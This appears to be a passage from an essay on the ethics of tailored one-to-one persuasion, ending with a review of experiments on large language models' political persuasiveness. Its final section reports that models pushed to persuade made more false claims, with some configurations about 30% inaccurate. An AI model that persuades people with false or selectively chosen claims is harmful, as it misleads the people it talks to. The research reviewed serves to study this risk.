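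A person's real reasons also help us predict what he will do. Someone who supports open source because it helps innovation will lose interest if it turns out to slow innovation, whereas someone who wants to spread power more widely may not. Readers who had never thought about the power of AI companies also lost the chance to consider the argument Ball found most important. He could have avoided all this with a sentence saying that he was mainly worried about power but that there were good economic arguments too.

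In Ball's defence, everyone knows that advocates stress what their audience cares about, and an article can give good reasons for a policy without explaining why its author supports it. The extra sentence can also do more harm than it seems to, because opponents like to quote the strangest thing a public figure has said, and officials who think an adviser's main worry is far-fetched may not listen to the rest. Other people have reasons they would rather keep private. A woman who campaigns for a hospice because of how her mother died doesn't owe that story to everyone who reads her leaflet.

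These considerations can justify not volunteering a reason, but they don't justify giving a false answer to someone who asks. They are also weaker if the hidden reason would matter to the listener's decision. Suppose Ana wants the tram because she has loved trams since she was a child. That has no bearing on how the pensioner should vote. Now suppose she wants it because it will raise the value of her house, and he rents. Her reason then bears on his vote, because the tram may raise his rent too. Gorin's Candidate Green was in a similar position, because many of her voters would have seen her real reason for running as a reason not to vote for her.

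### Being ready to answer for what you say

Chrisman (2022), in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, thinks that people who want to repair politics worry too much about sincerity. He distinguishes expressive sincerity, which means really thinking what you say, from discursive integrity, which means taking responsibility for it. Speakers with discursive integrity are ready to back up their claims when others disagree, or to modify them if they can't. Someone who meets every objection with "it's just my opinion" may be sincere but lacks integrity in this sense. Chrisman also knows philosophers who will defend a claim endlessly and leave him unsure whether they believe it.

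Chrisman argues that people often don't know what they think. Many say that eating meat causes terrible cruelty to animals, and go on eating it. There may be no definite answer to whether they believe this, and so none to whether they are sincere. But they can still respond to objections. Chrisman also argues that on controversial questions we can't rely on someone's word alone, because we can usually find someone else who says the opposite. We need to hear people's reasons and test them. On one prominent view of democracy, the losing side has reason to accept a majority decision only if people have had to give reasons for their views and consider the reasons against them.

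By this standard, Ball did nothing wrong if he was ready to defend what he wrote about innovation. Ana has some discursive integrity if she would tell the pensioner about the tax when he asked whether there was a catch, but none if she would tell him not to worry about it, however passionately she believes in the tram.

But her readiness makes no difference to a pensioner who knows too little to ask. So someone who argues in private with people who know less than she does has to do more than a public speaker to show the same integrity. In particular, she has to raise the most obvious objections herself. Chrisman adds that when we justify a view to fellow citizens, what should convince everyone matters, not just what convinces us or what we expect to convince them. Someone who makes a separate case to each voter may never give an argument that meets this standard.

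Discursive integrity can't fully replace sincerity. Chrisman mentions Mark Lance's example of a politician who justifies his claims well and withdraws them when he meets a good objection, but doesn't act on them because he doesn't really believe them. His speeches might be useful to someone writing an essay on the subject, but they are a poor guide for someone deciding whether to vote for him. Sincerity matters more when listeners rely on what the speaker will do next.

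Brian Carey takes a position in between, as Chrisman reports. He holds that people who justify the state's use of force should be honest about whether they believe the reasons they offer, but don't have to find those reasons convincing. Rawls asks much the same of conjecture, and Ball could have met this standard by adding his one sentence.

### Seeming to have an open mind

The last of the four complaints is that the speaker was never going to change her mind. Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, counts you as closed-minded towards an argument if you wouldn't lose confidence in your view even after spending a long time on the argument, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. Fantl thinks this is often the right attitude. If someone shows you a clever proof that 1 = 0 and you can't find the mistake, you shouldn't doubt arithmetic. The problem is letting the other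 person think you are open to persuasion.

The main example is the Listening Project, an organisation that tries to resolve community disputes by listening to people without judging them. Its founder, Herb Walters, talks to Jeff, a white man who says that race relations are hopeless and that Abraham Lincoln should have sent black people back to Africa. Instead of arguing, Walters asks what has made conditions in the local black neighbourhood so bad, and whether Jeff knows any black people who are trying to get off welfare. Jeff does know one, a woman nearby, and has let her use his phone to arrange job interviews. As he talks about her, he begins to question his belief that black people are lazy. He then says that inequality is partly about race and that it isn't fair.

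Fantl argues that Walters deceived Jeff by hiding his disagreement and his aim of changing Jeff's mind, and by seeming open to views he would never have accepted. Jeff might have been more guarded if he had known. One could reply that Walters only helped Jeff get past his own defensiveness. Fantl compares this with a case from Gorin, in which Gabriel needs a job but panics at the thought of an interview, so his friend Simon invites him to an office party and introduces him to the boss. Simon's trick seems fairly harmless, because Gabriel would like to be rid of his panic. But it is reasonable to be guarded with people whose minds are closed to you. Jeff would probably have wanted to stay guarded if he had known the truth, and Walters bypassed his guardedness without his consent.

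This is a good objection to how Walters treated Jeff, but it does less to discredit what Jeff came to believe. Jeff changed his mind by thinking about a woman he already knew. If Walters had confessed everything afterwards, Jeff might have been furious, but the confession wouldn't have given him any reason to think she was lazy after all. But Walters chose the questions, and questions can select evidence just as statements can. He asked about people who were trying to get off welfare and not about people who weren't, so he had some influence over which of Jeff's memories came up.

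The problem matters for tailored persuasion because a persuader has to find out what her listener thinks, and the obvious way is to ask. When Ana asks the pensioner what he makes of the tram, he may suppose that his answer could influence her. If she only wants to know which argument to use, he has misunderstood the conversation, and he may tell her things he wouldn't tell a salesman. A campaign badge would show him which side she is on, but not whether his answer could change her mind. If he says he can't walk as far as the stop, a sincere listener will treat this as a possible reason against the tram, not just as an obstacle to getting his vote.

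Fantl makes exceptions for roles in which people aren't expected to reveal their attitudes. Nobody should infer from a formal debate that the debaters are open to each other's arguments, and a teacher may call a weak essay promising. Members of a marginalised group may also pretend to be more open than they are if this is the only way to escape persecution, and extraordinarily high stakes might outweigh the wrong of pretending. In ordinary arguments, closed-minded people should either say that they are closed-minded, which tends to make them less persuasive, or not take part.

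That may be too bleak. Someone can be closed to a conclusion and still be curious about other things. Walters could have told Jeff that he disagreed strongly, that he hoped Jeff would think again, and that he really wanted to know how Jeff saw things. Jeff might have refused to talk. But people do sometimes talk frankly to those who disagree with them, and Jeff, knowing what Walters hoped for, could have decided for himself how guarded to be.

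### Would it still work if everyone knew?

Some philosophers test an act by imagining that it is public. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them couldn't be made public. He reasoned that if announcing a plan would lead everyone to oppose and defeat it, the plan must be unjust to them.

Suppose Ana's principle is to tell each neighbour about the benefit that matters most to him. She could announce this to the whole street and still persuade people. But if her principle is to do this and keep quiet about the tax, announcing it would prompt everyone to ask about the tax. So her tailoring passes Kant's test, but keeping quiet about the tax does not. The result depends on how we describe her principle, and she could cheat by calling it "helping my neighbours to see what they stand to gain". A fair description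 must include whatever she relies on to get her way.

Some innocent plans fail the test. You can't tell someone about their surprise party without spoiling it, and someone who bids £270,000 for a house can't tell the seller that she would pay £300,000. The test also allows some bad plans. Kant noticed that a person with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide his plans, because nobody can stop him. Likewise, the father who makes his daughter feel too guilty to visit New York could tell her exactly what he is doing, and it might still work.

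Sissela Bok proposed a different test in *Lying* (1978). She asked whether a liar could justify the lie to a public of reasonable people, including people who take the point of view of those deceived. She didn't think consulting one's own conscience was enough, because liars easily accept their own excuses. Bok designed the test for lies, but it can also apply to omissions and pressure.

| What someone does | Could it work if announced? (Kant) | Could she or he justify it to reasonable people? (Bok) |
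|---|---|---|
| Plans a surprise party | No | Yes. Most people like them and forgive the secrecy. |
| Hides the most she would pay for a house | No | Yes. Sellers do the same and expect it. |
| Makes his daughter feel guilty until she cancels a trip | Perhaps | Probably not. |
| Starts with the benefit that matters most to each neighbour | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps quiet about the tax so that nobody will consider it | No | Probably not. The people who will pay it would want to know. |

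Bok's test gives better answers in these cases, but only because it leaves more to judgement. We have to decide which people are reasonable and what they would accept, and two people who disagree about Ana may also disagree about that. Kant's test is cruder but easier to apply. Breakey's sunlight test resembles Kant's but also requires the listener's consent.

Imagining an argument made public is also different from finding out whether anyone has scrutinized it. Suppose two canvassers say the same true things to the pensioner, alone in his kitchen. During each visit, his niece, who works for the council, rings to say that she might drop in. The first canvasser is pleased, because the niece will know about the fares. The second makes an excuse to leave. If the niece had never rung, the visits would have been identical and nobody would have checked either canvasser's argument, but only the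 second was relying on that.

The pensioner is equally unprotected in both cases if the niece stays away. The first canvasser's good faith won't help him if she has honestly overlooked the tax. But only the second canvasser expects her argument to do worse in front of someone well informed, and she is keeping this from him. That is a fault in her even if he never suffers from it.

Still, people can have good reasons for not wanting anyone to check. The second canvasser may be shy, or the niece may be such a skilled debater that she can make anything sound ridiculous. You can be right about a tram and still lose an argument about it, just as you can know that 1 doesn't equal 0 without being able to refute a clever proof that it does.

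Confidences are another exception. Suppose a woman warns a friend that his new business partner cheated her brother. She won't repeat this in front of the partner, and she won't let her friend call her brother, who is afraid of being sued. Her friend can't check the story, but she isn't trying to hide a weakness in it. She can tell him she has promised not to say more, and he can take that into account when deciding how much to believe her.

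A dissident in a police state may argue for free elections with one trusted colleague at a time. If the police found out, his campaign would be over, so he fails Kant's publicity test if the public includes the police. Yet his colleagues could know all his methods and still find his arguments just as convincing.

It therefore helps to ask whom the speaker has to hide something from for the persuasion to work, and why. The dissident needs to hide from people who would punish him for speaking. If Ana is silent about the tax for the worse reason, she needs to hide it from the people whose votes she wants, because it would count against her. Surprise parties show that even this kind of hiding isn't always wrong, but voters are seldom glad afterwards that a canvasser hid a tax from them.

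### Starting from what the listener believes

There is also a positive case for tailoring, at least as old as Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that a truly skilled speaker would know the different kinds of soul and which speeches persuade each, and would offer simple speeches to simple souls and complex ones to complex souls. He complains that a written text can't do this, because it repeats the same words to everybody, whether or not they are suited to it, and that it can't defend itself when attacked. Socrates also says that the speaker must know the truth about his subject, but this doesn't guarantee sincerity, since he points out that the same knowledge helps a speaker deceive people.

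Good teachers tailor their arguments like this all the time. Suppose one pupil thinks 0.35 is bigger than 0.4, because 35 is bigger than 4. Another has noticed that tenths are bigger than hundredths, and concludes that 0.4 is bigger than 0.65. The teacher gets the first pupil to write 0.4 as 0.40, and reminds the second that 0.65 contains six tenths. She chooses each argument for its effect on the pupil, speaks to each pupil alone, and doesn't tell either what she told the other.

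Nobody thinks the teacher has manipulated her two pupils, and her being a teacher is only part of the reason. Both pupils end up understanding the same thing and can compare other decimals without her help. If they swapped notes, they would understand it better. Ana's neighbours all end up voting yes, but none of them has learned enough about the tram to judge it without her.

A speaker who doesn't tailor her argument may give her listener no reason at all to accept its conclusion. Ballantyne's *The Fog of Debate* lists four mistakes persuaders often make: they misjudge what their audience already thinks, wrongly assume that the audience understands the argument, wrongly assume that the argument justifies the audience in accepting the conclusion, or misread how the audience reacts.

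People often seem to misjudge what their opponents think. Ballantyne describes a survey of English professors in California who disagreed about which literary works belonged in the canon. Both sides exaggerated how far apart they were, and underestimated how much they agreed about which books to put on an introductory course. In other research, the political partisans most involved in trying to persuade others had the least accurate views of their opponents' attitudes. It is useless and insulting to tell someone why an extreme view is wrong when he doesn't hold it. A persuader who first asks what someone thinks, and listens to the answer, is less likely to do this.

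Ballantyne also points out that people with different evidence can be justified in believing different things. The argument that convinced a speaker may therefore give her listener no good reason to agree. This is a problem for anyone who thinks sincere speakers should always give the reasons that moved them. Suppose Ana supports the tram because of a 200-page traffic model, which she has the training to assess. The pensioner can't assess it, so he would have to take her word for it. But he can check a claim about free travel by ringing the council. Giving her own reason would reveal more about her, while giving one he can check would leave more of the decision to his judgement. She could easily do both, by telling him that the traffic model convinced her and then explaining what he can check himself.

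People nearly always leave steps out of their arguments, and Ballantyne compares these abbreviated arguments to IOUs because a listener can ask the speaker to supply the missing steps. The pensioner can ask Ana for them in his kitchen, but she can still misread him. To avoid a debate, polite people often nod at arguments they don't accept, and on a doorstep it is easy to mistake their wish to end the conversation for agreement.

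Ana needs to start from what each listener believes, so she should begin with free travel at one door and customers at another. But that doesn't justify stopping there. A teacher who began with what the pensioner already understood about the tram would also bring up the tax before leaving.

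## Pressure and intrusion in one-to-one argument

Suppose Ana tells the pensioner everything, including the tax, and means every word. She is still sitting at his kitchen table, and he has to answer her. People sometimes complain that a skilled arguer bullied them into agreeing, even when they can't point to anything false, missing or insincere in the argument.

### Can an argument force anyone?

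Robert Nozick complained in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that philosophers use arguments to push people around. He disliked the view that a successful argument "forces someone to a belief", whether or not that person wants to hold it. He admitted that someone who refuses the belief faces only the weak penalty of being called irrational, and joked that philosophers might prefer arguments so powerful that anyone who rejected the conclusion would die. He wanted to explain how things could be true rather than prove them to people who didn't want to believe them.

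This complaint confuses the force of evidence with coercion. If the pensioner looks at a timetable and sees that the last tram leaves at eleven, he can't help believing it, but nobody has threatened him. Coercion changes the consequences of a choice, whereas the timetable only shows him when the tram leaves. He would be worse off if he could decide to believe that it left at midnight, because he might miss it.

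The prospect of being called irrational discourages people from disagreeing, whether or not the conclusion is true. This pressure is weak in a seminar, because people go there to argue, but it may be stronger in a kitchen. The pensioner may not want to look slow in front of a neighbour he sees every day, and nobody else is there to say that they aren't convinced either. Ana would be threatening him if she said she would tell the whole street that he couldn't answer her. Merely looking disappointed isn't a threat, but it still gives him a reason to nod that is unrelated to her argument about trams.

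Such reasons probably change what people say more than what they believe. The pensioner can agree with Ana at the table and still vote no, because the ballot is secret. A petition would be harder to refuse, because he would have to sign it or decline in front of her. The awkwardness may also affect his beliefs indirectly, if he stops looking for objections because he wouldn't dare to raise one.

Ana can't remove this pressure just by arguing calmly. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses what the philosopher Vid Simoniti calls the objective style, in which speakers lay out their evidence plainly and keep their own position out of it. McKenna doubts that two people in conversation can separate the force of an argument from the force of the person giving it. In one example, Craig has a chronic condition and his doctor is keen on a particular device. The doctor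 gives good arguments for it at length, but can say little about the inconvenience, because he has never lived with the condition. He also decides which treatments Craig can have. McKenna holds that the doctor would be disrespecting Craig's autonomy by pressing these arguments, even though Craig could rationally accept them.

The doctor's power and his ignorance are separate problems. He could deal with his ignorance by admitting it and putting Craig in touch with someone who uses the device. He can't give up his power so easily, and Craig needs his advice, so some argument from him must be acceptable. But he can stop arguing once Craig has understood, and make it clear that refusing the device won't affect the rest of Craig's treatment.

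### Good reasons at the wrong time

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that merely giving a person reasons can be paternalistic, though philosophers often assume it cannot. In Tsai's example, Claire has just been admitted to several law schools and several philosophy PhD programmes, and has a month to decide. That evening, her father presents her with income statistics, job-placement data and testimonials about how each profession treats women, to get her to choose law. He doubts that she will consider everything she should, and nothing she says could change his mind.

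*The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) sets out three conditions that Tsai considers jointly sufficient for paternalism. Claire's father meets all three. He distrusts her ability to gather and weigh the evidence, conveys this distrust to her, and intrudes on her thinking before she has had a chance to do it herself. His statistics may all be correct, but if Claire would have started by asking how she wants to spend her days and now starts with salaries, he has changed the question she is answering. She may feel that the choice is less her own, even if she would have chosen law anyway.

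Distrust can't be the whole problem, because nearly all persuasion involves some. Claire's father would have little reason to show her an article if he were certain she had already taken it into account. Galley therefore treats each of the three conditions as a matter of degree. Her father could have given her one article she might have missed, told her the decision was hers, and listened to her reasons for preferring philosophy. He would still have met all three conditions to some extent, but it is hard to see what he would have done wrong.

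*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be objectionable, but holds that it is wrong when it goes against the listener's will. This explains why Claire's father could have given her the same statistics without wronging her if she had asked for them. This account is less helpful if she has never said whether she wants advice, and most people in her position haven't.

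The philosopher Terry Price worries instead that persuaders get people to defer to them. Galley replies that someone who accepts a conclusion because he sees why the reasons support it hasn't simply deferred. The fault lies in giving reasons without being willing to hear any, as when a speaker tells the listener to stop arguing and think about what she has said. Claire's father does this, and Ana would too if she treated everything the pensioner said as an interruption.

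Mitchell and Douglas think that a persuader also needs standing, which depends on when she speaks and on her relationship to the listener. Suppose Bertha has just found out she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, offers her some very good arguments without being asked. Alice speaks too early, because Bertha has had no time to think, and she barely knows Bertha. A close friend might be entitled to say the same things, especially if she offered them only as suggestions.

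Alice can also speak up too late. If Bertha has already booked an appointment or told her partner that they are having a baby, Alice implies that she has chosen wrongly. Mitchell and Douglas consider this even more disrespectful than implying that she might choose wrongly. Alice may also make Bertha doubt her ability to make important decisions. But what Alice knows matters. A friend who has signed a contract with a swindler and can still cancel it will want to know about the swindler, however firmly he has made up his mind.

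A close relationship gives someone more standing to speak, but it can also make them harder to ignore. Claire's father has a better claim to speak than Alice does, yet Claire may find it much harder to walk away from him than Bertha would from an acquaintance. Ana has standing for a different reason. She will pay the tax and live with the tram, so the pensioner's vote is partly her business in a way that Bertha's pregnancy is not Alice's. Ana's call also doesn't come too early, unless she makes it on the day the council announces its plans.

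### Beliefs that people need

Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that there is a presumption against trying to change people's political beliefs, even when the persuader is polite and the listener is her equal. The argument assumes that people maintain many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to their friends, and that they, or the people around them, take those beliefs as evidence of their good judgement.

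A man who doubts that the climate is changing may lose his friends if he changes his mind, because they all doubt it too. A woman who argues with him and ignores this risk is being insensitive. If she tells him that he holds the belief mainly to keep his friends, she insults his intelligence. She could avoid both problems by shaping her argument around his friendships without mentioning them, but Marshall thinks she would then be manipulating him.

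Marshall's main example of this last approach comes from the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. They studied canvassers who listened without judging, told stories about transgender people or undocumented immigrants, and in some cases asked voters to recall being judged for being different. These conversations typically took about ten minutes and shifted voters' opinions by several percentage points for several months. Marshall objects that the canvassers seem open-minded when they aren't, and don't reveal that they learned to tell stories because stories make people less critical. Protecting a vulnerable group may justify this, but a voter who found out could still reasonably resent it.

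The evidence for Marshall's assumptions is uneven. A large replication study found that people's social identities affect how well they evaluate evidence, but this doesn't show that people keep most of their political beliefs mainly for personal reasons. Marshall knows of no study that directly measures how closely such beliefs are tied to people's sense of their own competence. One survey provides indirect evidence, finding that American liberals and conservatives tended to think each other more unintelligent than immoral.

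If the first assumption is false of a belief, the whole argument fails for that belief, because there is no important personal reason to ignore, expose or exploit. If only the second is false, the persuader can discuss the personal reasons openly without insulting anyone. Marshall suggests that this is the case for some private religious convictions. Both assumptions may well be false of the pensioner's view of the tram. It would be different if the town had split into two camps and he had kept a No poster in his window for a year.

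Even when both assumptions are true, the charge of insensitivity seems exaggerated. Marshall compares ignoring someone's personal reasons to throwing away the cardamom that person was about to put in his soup. But an argument doesn't take away a belief, since the man with the sceptical friends can listen to it and go on believing what he did before. In Marshall's better example, a man sits at a table inviting passers-by to change his mind about the moon landing, and a skilled debater demolishes his whole view of the world. The man agreed to a debate without realising how much he could lose. That gives the debater a good reason to stop when the man is visibly distressed, but a weaker reason not to start the debate at all.

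The charge of manipulation may also be too broad. McKenna defends presenting climate change to conservatives as a business opportunity, because this can remove an obstacle that was keeping them from appreciating the evidence. Someone who then changes his mind does so rationally. Marshall could agree and still object to how the speaker handled him. But the speaker could openly tell him, "I thought you'd want to hear about the business side first", without accusing him of believing things to please his friends. If her argument would work just as well after she said this, she is hardly manipulating him.

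Marshall suggests gentler approaches, such as aiming only to make the listener slightly less confident, or talking without trying to change their mind at all. The blues musician Daryl Davis approached Roger Kelly, a Ku Klux Klan leader, because he wanted to understand Kelly's racism. They talked for years, and Kelly eventually left the Klan. Few campaigns have that much time, and a canvasser who copied Davis to win votes would be faking the curiosity that made Davis's approach respectful.

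### The insult in not bothering

Galley, whose dissertation Marshall supervised, worries about people who don't try to persuade. In Galley's example, David, a professor, stops at a diner on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation. His waitress, Rebecca, is five months pregnant and says she will refuse all vaccines for her child because the government has falsified the science. David has his arguments ready, but he decides that she can't weigh evidence on this subject, so he says nothing.

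Galley thinks David treats Rebecca paternalistically, because he replaces her judgement of what she can understand with his own. In Galley's view, he should assume that she has made a mistake, perhaps by trusting a bad source, and could correct it if someone gave her good reasons. On this view, distrusting people's ability to reason is not normally a good enough reason to give up on them.

By Mitchell and Douglas's standards, David may have no standing to lecture a stranger about her child, though the child's health gives him a better excuse than Alice had. Galley accepts that he could keep quiet because Rebecca is busy, because he doesn't know enough, or because their worldviews differ too much. His reason for keeping quiet therefore matters, but Rebecca can't tell whether a silent customer is being tactful or has dismissed her.

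Claire's father distrusts her too, but by giving her reasons he at least assumes that she can respond to them. In this way he shows Claire more respect than David shows Rebecca. David may still do less damage, since Rebecca never learns what he thinks of her, though her child may suffer if David could have persuaded her.

Galley's argument also applies to the people a campaign leaves out. If Ana skips the last house on the street because she thinks the man there is too stupid to follow her argument, she disrespects him. Skipping it because he has already decided how to vote is not disrespectful.

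Galley is also suspicious of some tailoring, including "pandering", which means appealing to something the listener already cares about. An example is telling a meat-eater how meat affects a problem that already worries him. Galley thinks this shows some distrust, because it tries to get around defects in his reasoning. That seems too harsh. When Ana tells the shopkeeper about new customers, she assumes that he can recognise a good reason. She would be showing distrust only if she picked that reason because she thought he couldn't understand the others.

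### When it is reasonable not to listen

Some people avoid good arguers altogether. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss why in *Fear of persuasion*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Hanson first suggests that listeners fear the speaker has chosen her arguments by criteria they don't share. Callard is sometimes afraid that Hanson will persuade her, even though she doesn't suspect him of this. She is happy to read what he writes, because she can ignore it, but in conversation he will ask her why she disagrees.

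Hanson thinks this is because people in a conversation are supposed to either answer a good argument or accept it. Readers don't have to, because nobody is watching them. Callard ends up thinking that she mostly fears being refuted and discovering that she has no good reasons for a view that seemed obvious.

This second fear isn't a good reason to refuse to listen, since someone who has no good reasons for a view is better off knowing that. But the first fear can be. Suppose a brilliant arguer can make a convincing case for a claim 95% of the time if it is true and 90% if it is false, while a clumsy one can do so 60% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. If you start out 50% confident in the claim, a convincing case from the clumsy arguer should raise your confidence to 86%, but one from the brilliant arguer should raise it only to 51%. If you know you would find both equally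 persuasive, you may be better off not listening to the brilliant one.

It is therefore reasonable to avoid a strong arguer if she could have made the opposite view sound just as good, you can't check what she says, and you would have to act before you had time to think. A salesman who wants a signature today is an example. Avoiding her is less reasonable if you can hear her out and decide next week. Hanson recommends accepting that an argument counts in favour of a conclusion without accepting the conclusion, because there may be considerations nobody has mentioned. The pensioner could tell Ana that free travel is a good point and that he wants to find out what the tram will cost. Callard worries that people who promise to think about something later seldom do, so the pensioner should probably ring the council that afternoon.

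He can also close the door. He doesn't owe Ana a debate in his own kitchen, even if he would learn something from it.

### What an audience would change

Most of these wrongs are not manipulation, and moving the conversation to a public meeting would make some of them worse.

| What goes wrong | Is it manipulation? | What would a public meeting do? |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing has a social cost | Not usually. A threat is coercion, but on some theories nagging is manipulation. | It could give the listener allies, but more people would see him lose. |
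| The speaker intrudes on a personal decision | No. The listener can see what she is doing. | Make it worse. Bertha would lose her privacy too. |
| The speaker ignores what a belief does for the listener | No. She is insensitive. | Probably make it worse. He would have to change his mind in front of his friends. |
| The speaker tells him that he believes something only to fit in | No. She is insulting him. | Make it much worse. |
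| The speaker secretly works on his pride or his need for friends | Yes, if it depends on his not noticing. | Often help. Someone else might notice, and the same trick might not work on everyone. |
| The speaker doesn't bother with him because she thinks he can't reason | No. She isn't trying to influence him. | Help. She would have to address him along with everyone else. |

A public meeting may also make people think harder. McKenna draws on psychological research suggesting that people assess an argument more carefully if they expect to have to justify their view. The pensioner may examine the case for the tram more closely if he thinks someone will ask him about it, provided he isn't too embarrassed to speak.

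Speaking to everyone can also make advice less insulting. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that general laws carry less risk of stigma than paternalism between individuals, because they don't single anyone out. The same can be true of persuasion. Nobody will mind if Ana puts a leaflet through every door explaining how to fill in the ballot paper, but if she explains it only to the pensioner, he may wonder why she thought he needed help.

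## How much personalisation adds to AI persuasion

In most experiments so far, personalisation based on details such as a person's age, job and politics has made AI systems only slightly more persuasive. A chatbot could use those details in a separate conversation with every voter in the country, whereas Ana can knock on perhaps fifty doors before the vote.

Discussions of these experiments often run together three questions that are easy to separate in Ana's case:

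- Does she do better by talking to the pensioner than by leaving him a leaflet?
- Does she do better if she has read a file about him before she knocks?
- Does she do better by changing her argument as she hears his replies?

A chatbot may persuade people without prior information about them, and it can still adapt to what they type.

### What a file on the listener adds

The best evidence on how much personalisation adds comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model was told to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average,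 and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

In some conversations, the model had personal data about the participant. The simplest method used their first rating and their explanation of it, and other methods also used nine facts, such as age, gender and party. Models without personal data moved people by 8.5 points. Personal data added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

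Most of the other changes the researchers studied made more difference:

| Change | Extra movement, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, in open-source models | 2.32 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, in leading commercial models | 0.63 |
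| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

A reward model here is a second model that predicts which of a dozen or more possible replies will persuade best. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in their post-training, the training a developer adds after a model has learned from a huge body of text. Personal data had the smallest effect on persuasion, though not by much, since reward models made the leading commercial models only slightly more persuasive than personal data did.

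Personal data can help a persuader only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose Ana has two arguments, and each neighbour's view shifts 10 points if he hears the one that suits him and 9 points if he hears the other. If she picks at random, she shifts views by 9.5 points on average, so knowing which argument suits each neighbour would add only half a point. If the wrong argument had no effect, that knowledge would add five points.

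Hackenburg and colleagues think their result supports theories that people respond to political messages in much the same way. But the gain could also be small because the file is a poor guide to which argument will work better. If Ana's file led to the right argument only three times out of four, the gain from using it would be a quarter of the difference between the two arguments. A gain of 0.43 points would then mean a difference of about 1.7 points.

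A chatbot may also have less need to choose between arguments. Ana has two minutes on a doorstep, so she has to pick one benefit. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. If it were arguing for the tram, it would probably mention clean air to everybody, whether or not it knew who had asthma.

### More facts, and more false ones

Telling the model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any of seven other prompts did. One of those prompts told it to use deep canvassing, the sympathetic, non-judgmental method that Broockman and Kalla studied in door-to-door conversations. That prompt worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. On average, each extra factual claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

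Many of the claims were false, which makes this result less encouraging for anyone who hopes that people change their minds because of reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with a language model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was instructed to use information, against 78% with other prompts. The newer version was more persuasive than the older one but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. The researchers estimate that a campaign combining all the most persuasive methods would move people by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate.

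The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Another kind of training made models more accurate without making them noticeably less persuasive. So an honest chatbot that said just as much might be about as persuasive. But a developer who trains a system only to persuade shouldn't expect it to behave like Peter, the candidate who sticks to well-evidenced arguments.

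### Talking and reading

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word message from GPT-4o, which moved them 6.1 points. A conversation with the same model moved people 2.94 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and a conversation moved them 3.60 points more.

This advantage may have causes other than the model adapting to each reply. The conversations were also longer than the messages, had room for more claims, and may have held people's attention better. To isolate adaptation, researchers could show each participant a conversation of the same length that the model had already had with someone else. None of the experiments described here does this.

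Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither personalised messages nor conversations were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 argue with 3,681 Americans about immigration or about politics in schools. Some people read one generic message. Others read a message GPT-4 wrote using their demographic details and opinions. The rest had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which had the same information about them and either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing. Most of these treatments moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and motivational interviewing often did worst.

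The two sets of results about personal data are compatible. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43 points. The results about conversation do conflict. GPT-4 was an older model, and the conversations were deliberately short, but nobody has shown that either explains the difference.

Argyle and colleagues also summarised the main argument of each message or conversation in one sentence, and found that the summaries overlapped strongly between conditions. GPT-4 seems mostly to have tailored how it put the argument. The overlap makes the experiment well controlled, but it limits how far the result applies to someone like Ana, who gives the man with asthma and the shopkeeper different reasons.

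In an earlier study, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), the model did have instructions to tailor its arguments to each person, as well as its tone and style. Its targeted messages were no more persuasive than its best untargeted one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with their critics that this doesn't show personalisation can't work, and said that better models or other methods might succeed.

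### Comparisons that flatter personalisation

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 people had short debates with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents had details about the participant, such as age and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person.

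That comparison changes two things at once, because GPT-4 replaces the human and also has personal details. To measure the effect of the details alone, we have to compare GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them. The article originally reported this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and withdrew that claim. The details raised the odds by 48.7%, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. The experiment was too small to tell whether the details had no effect or more than doubled the odds.

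Other studies compare a message that suits the reader with one that suits somebody else. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate more to politicians who used matching messages. But a left-wing voter who prefers a left-wing message to a right-wing one may not prefer it to a good message written for everybody.

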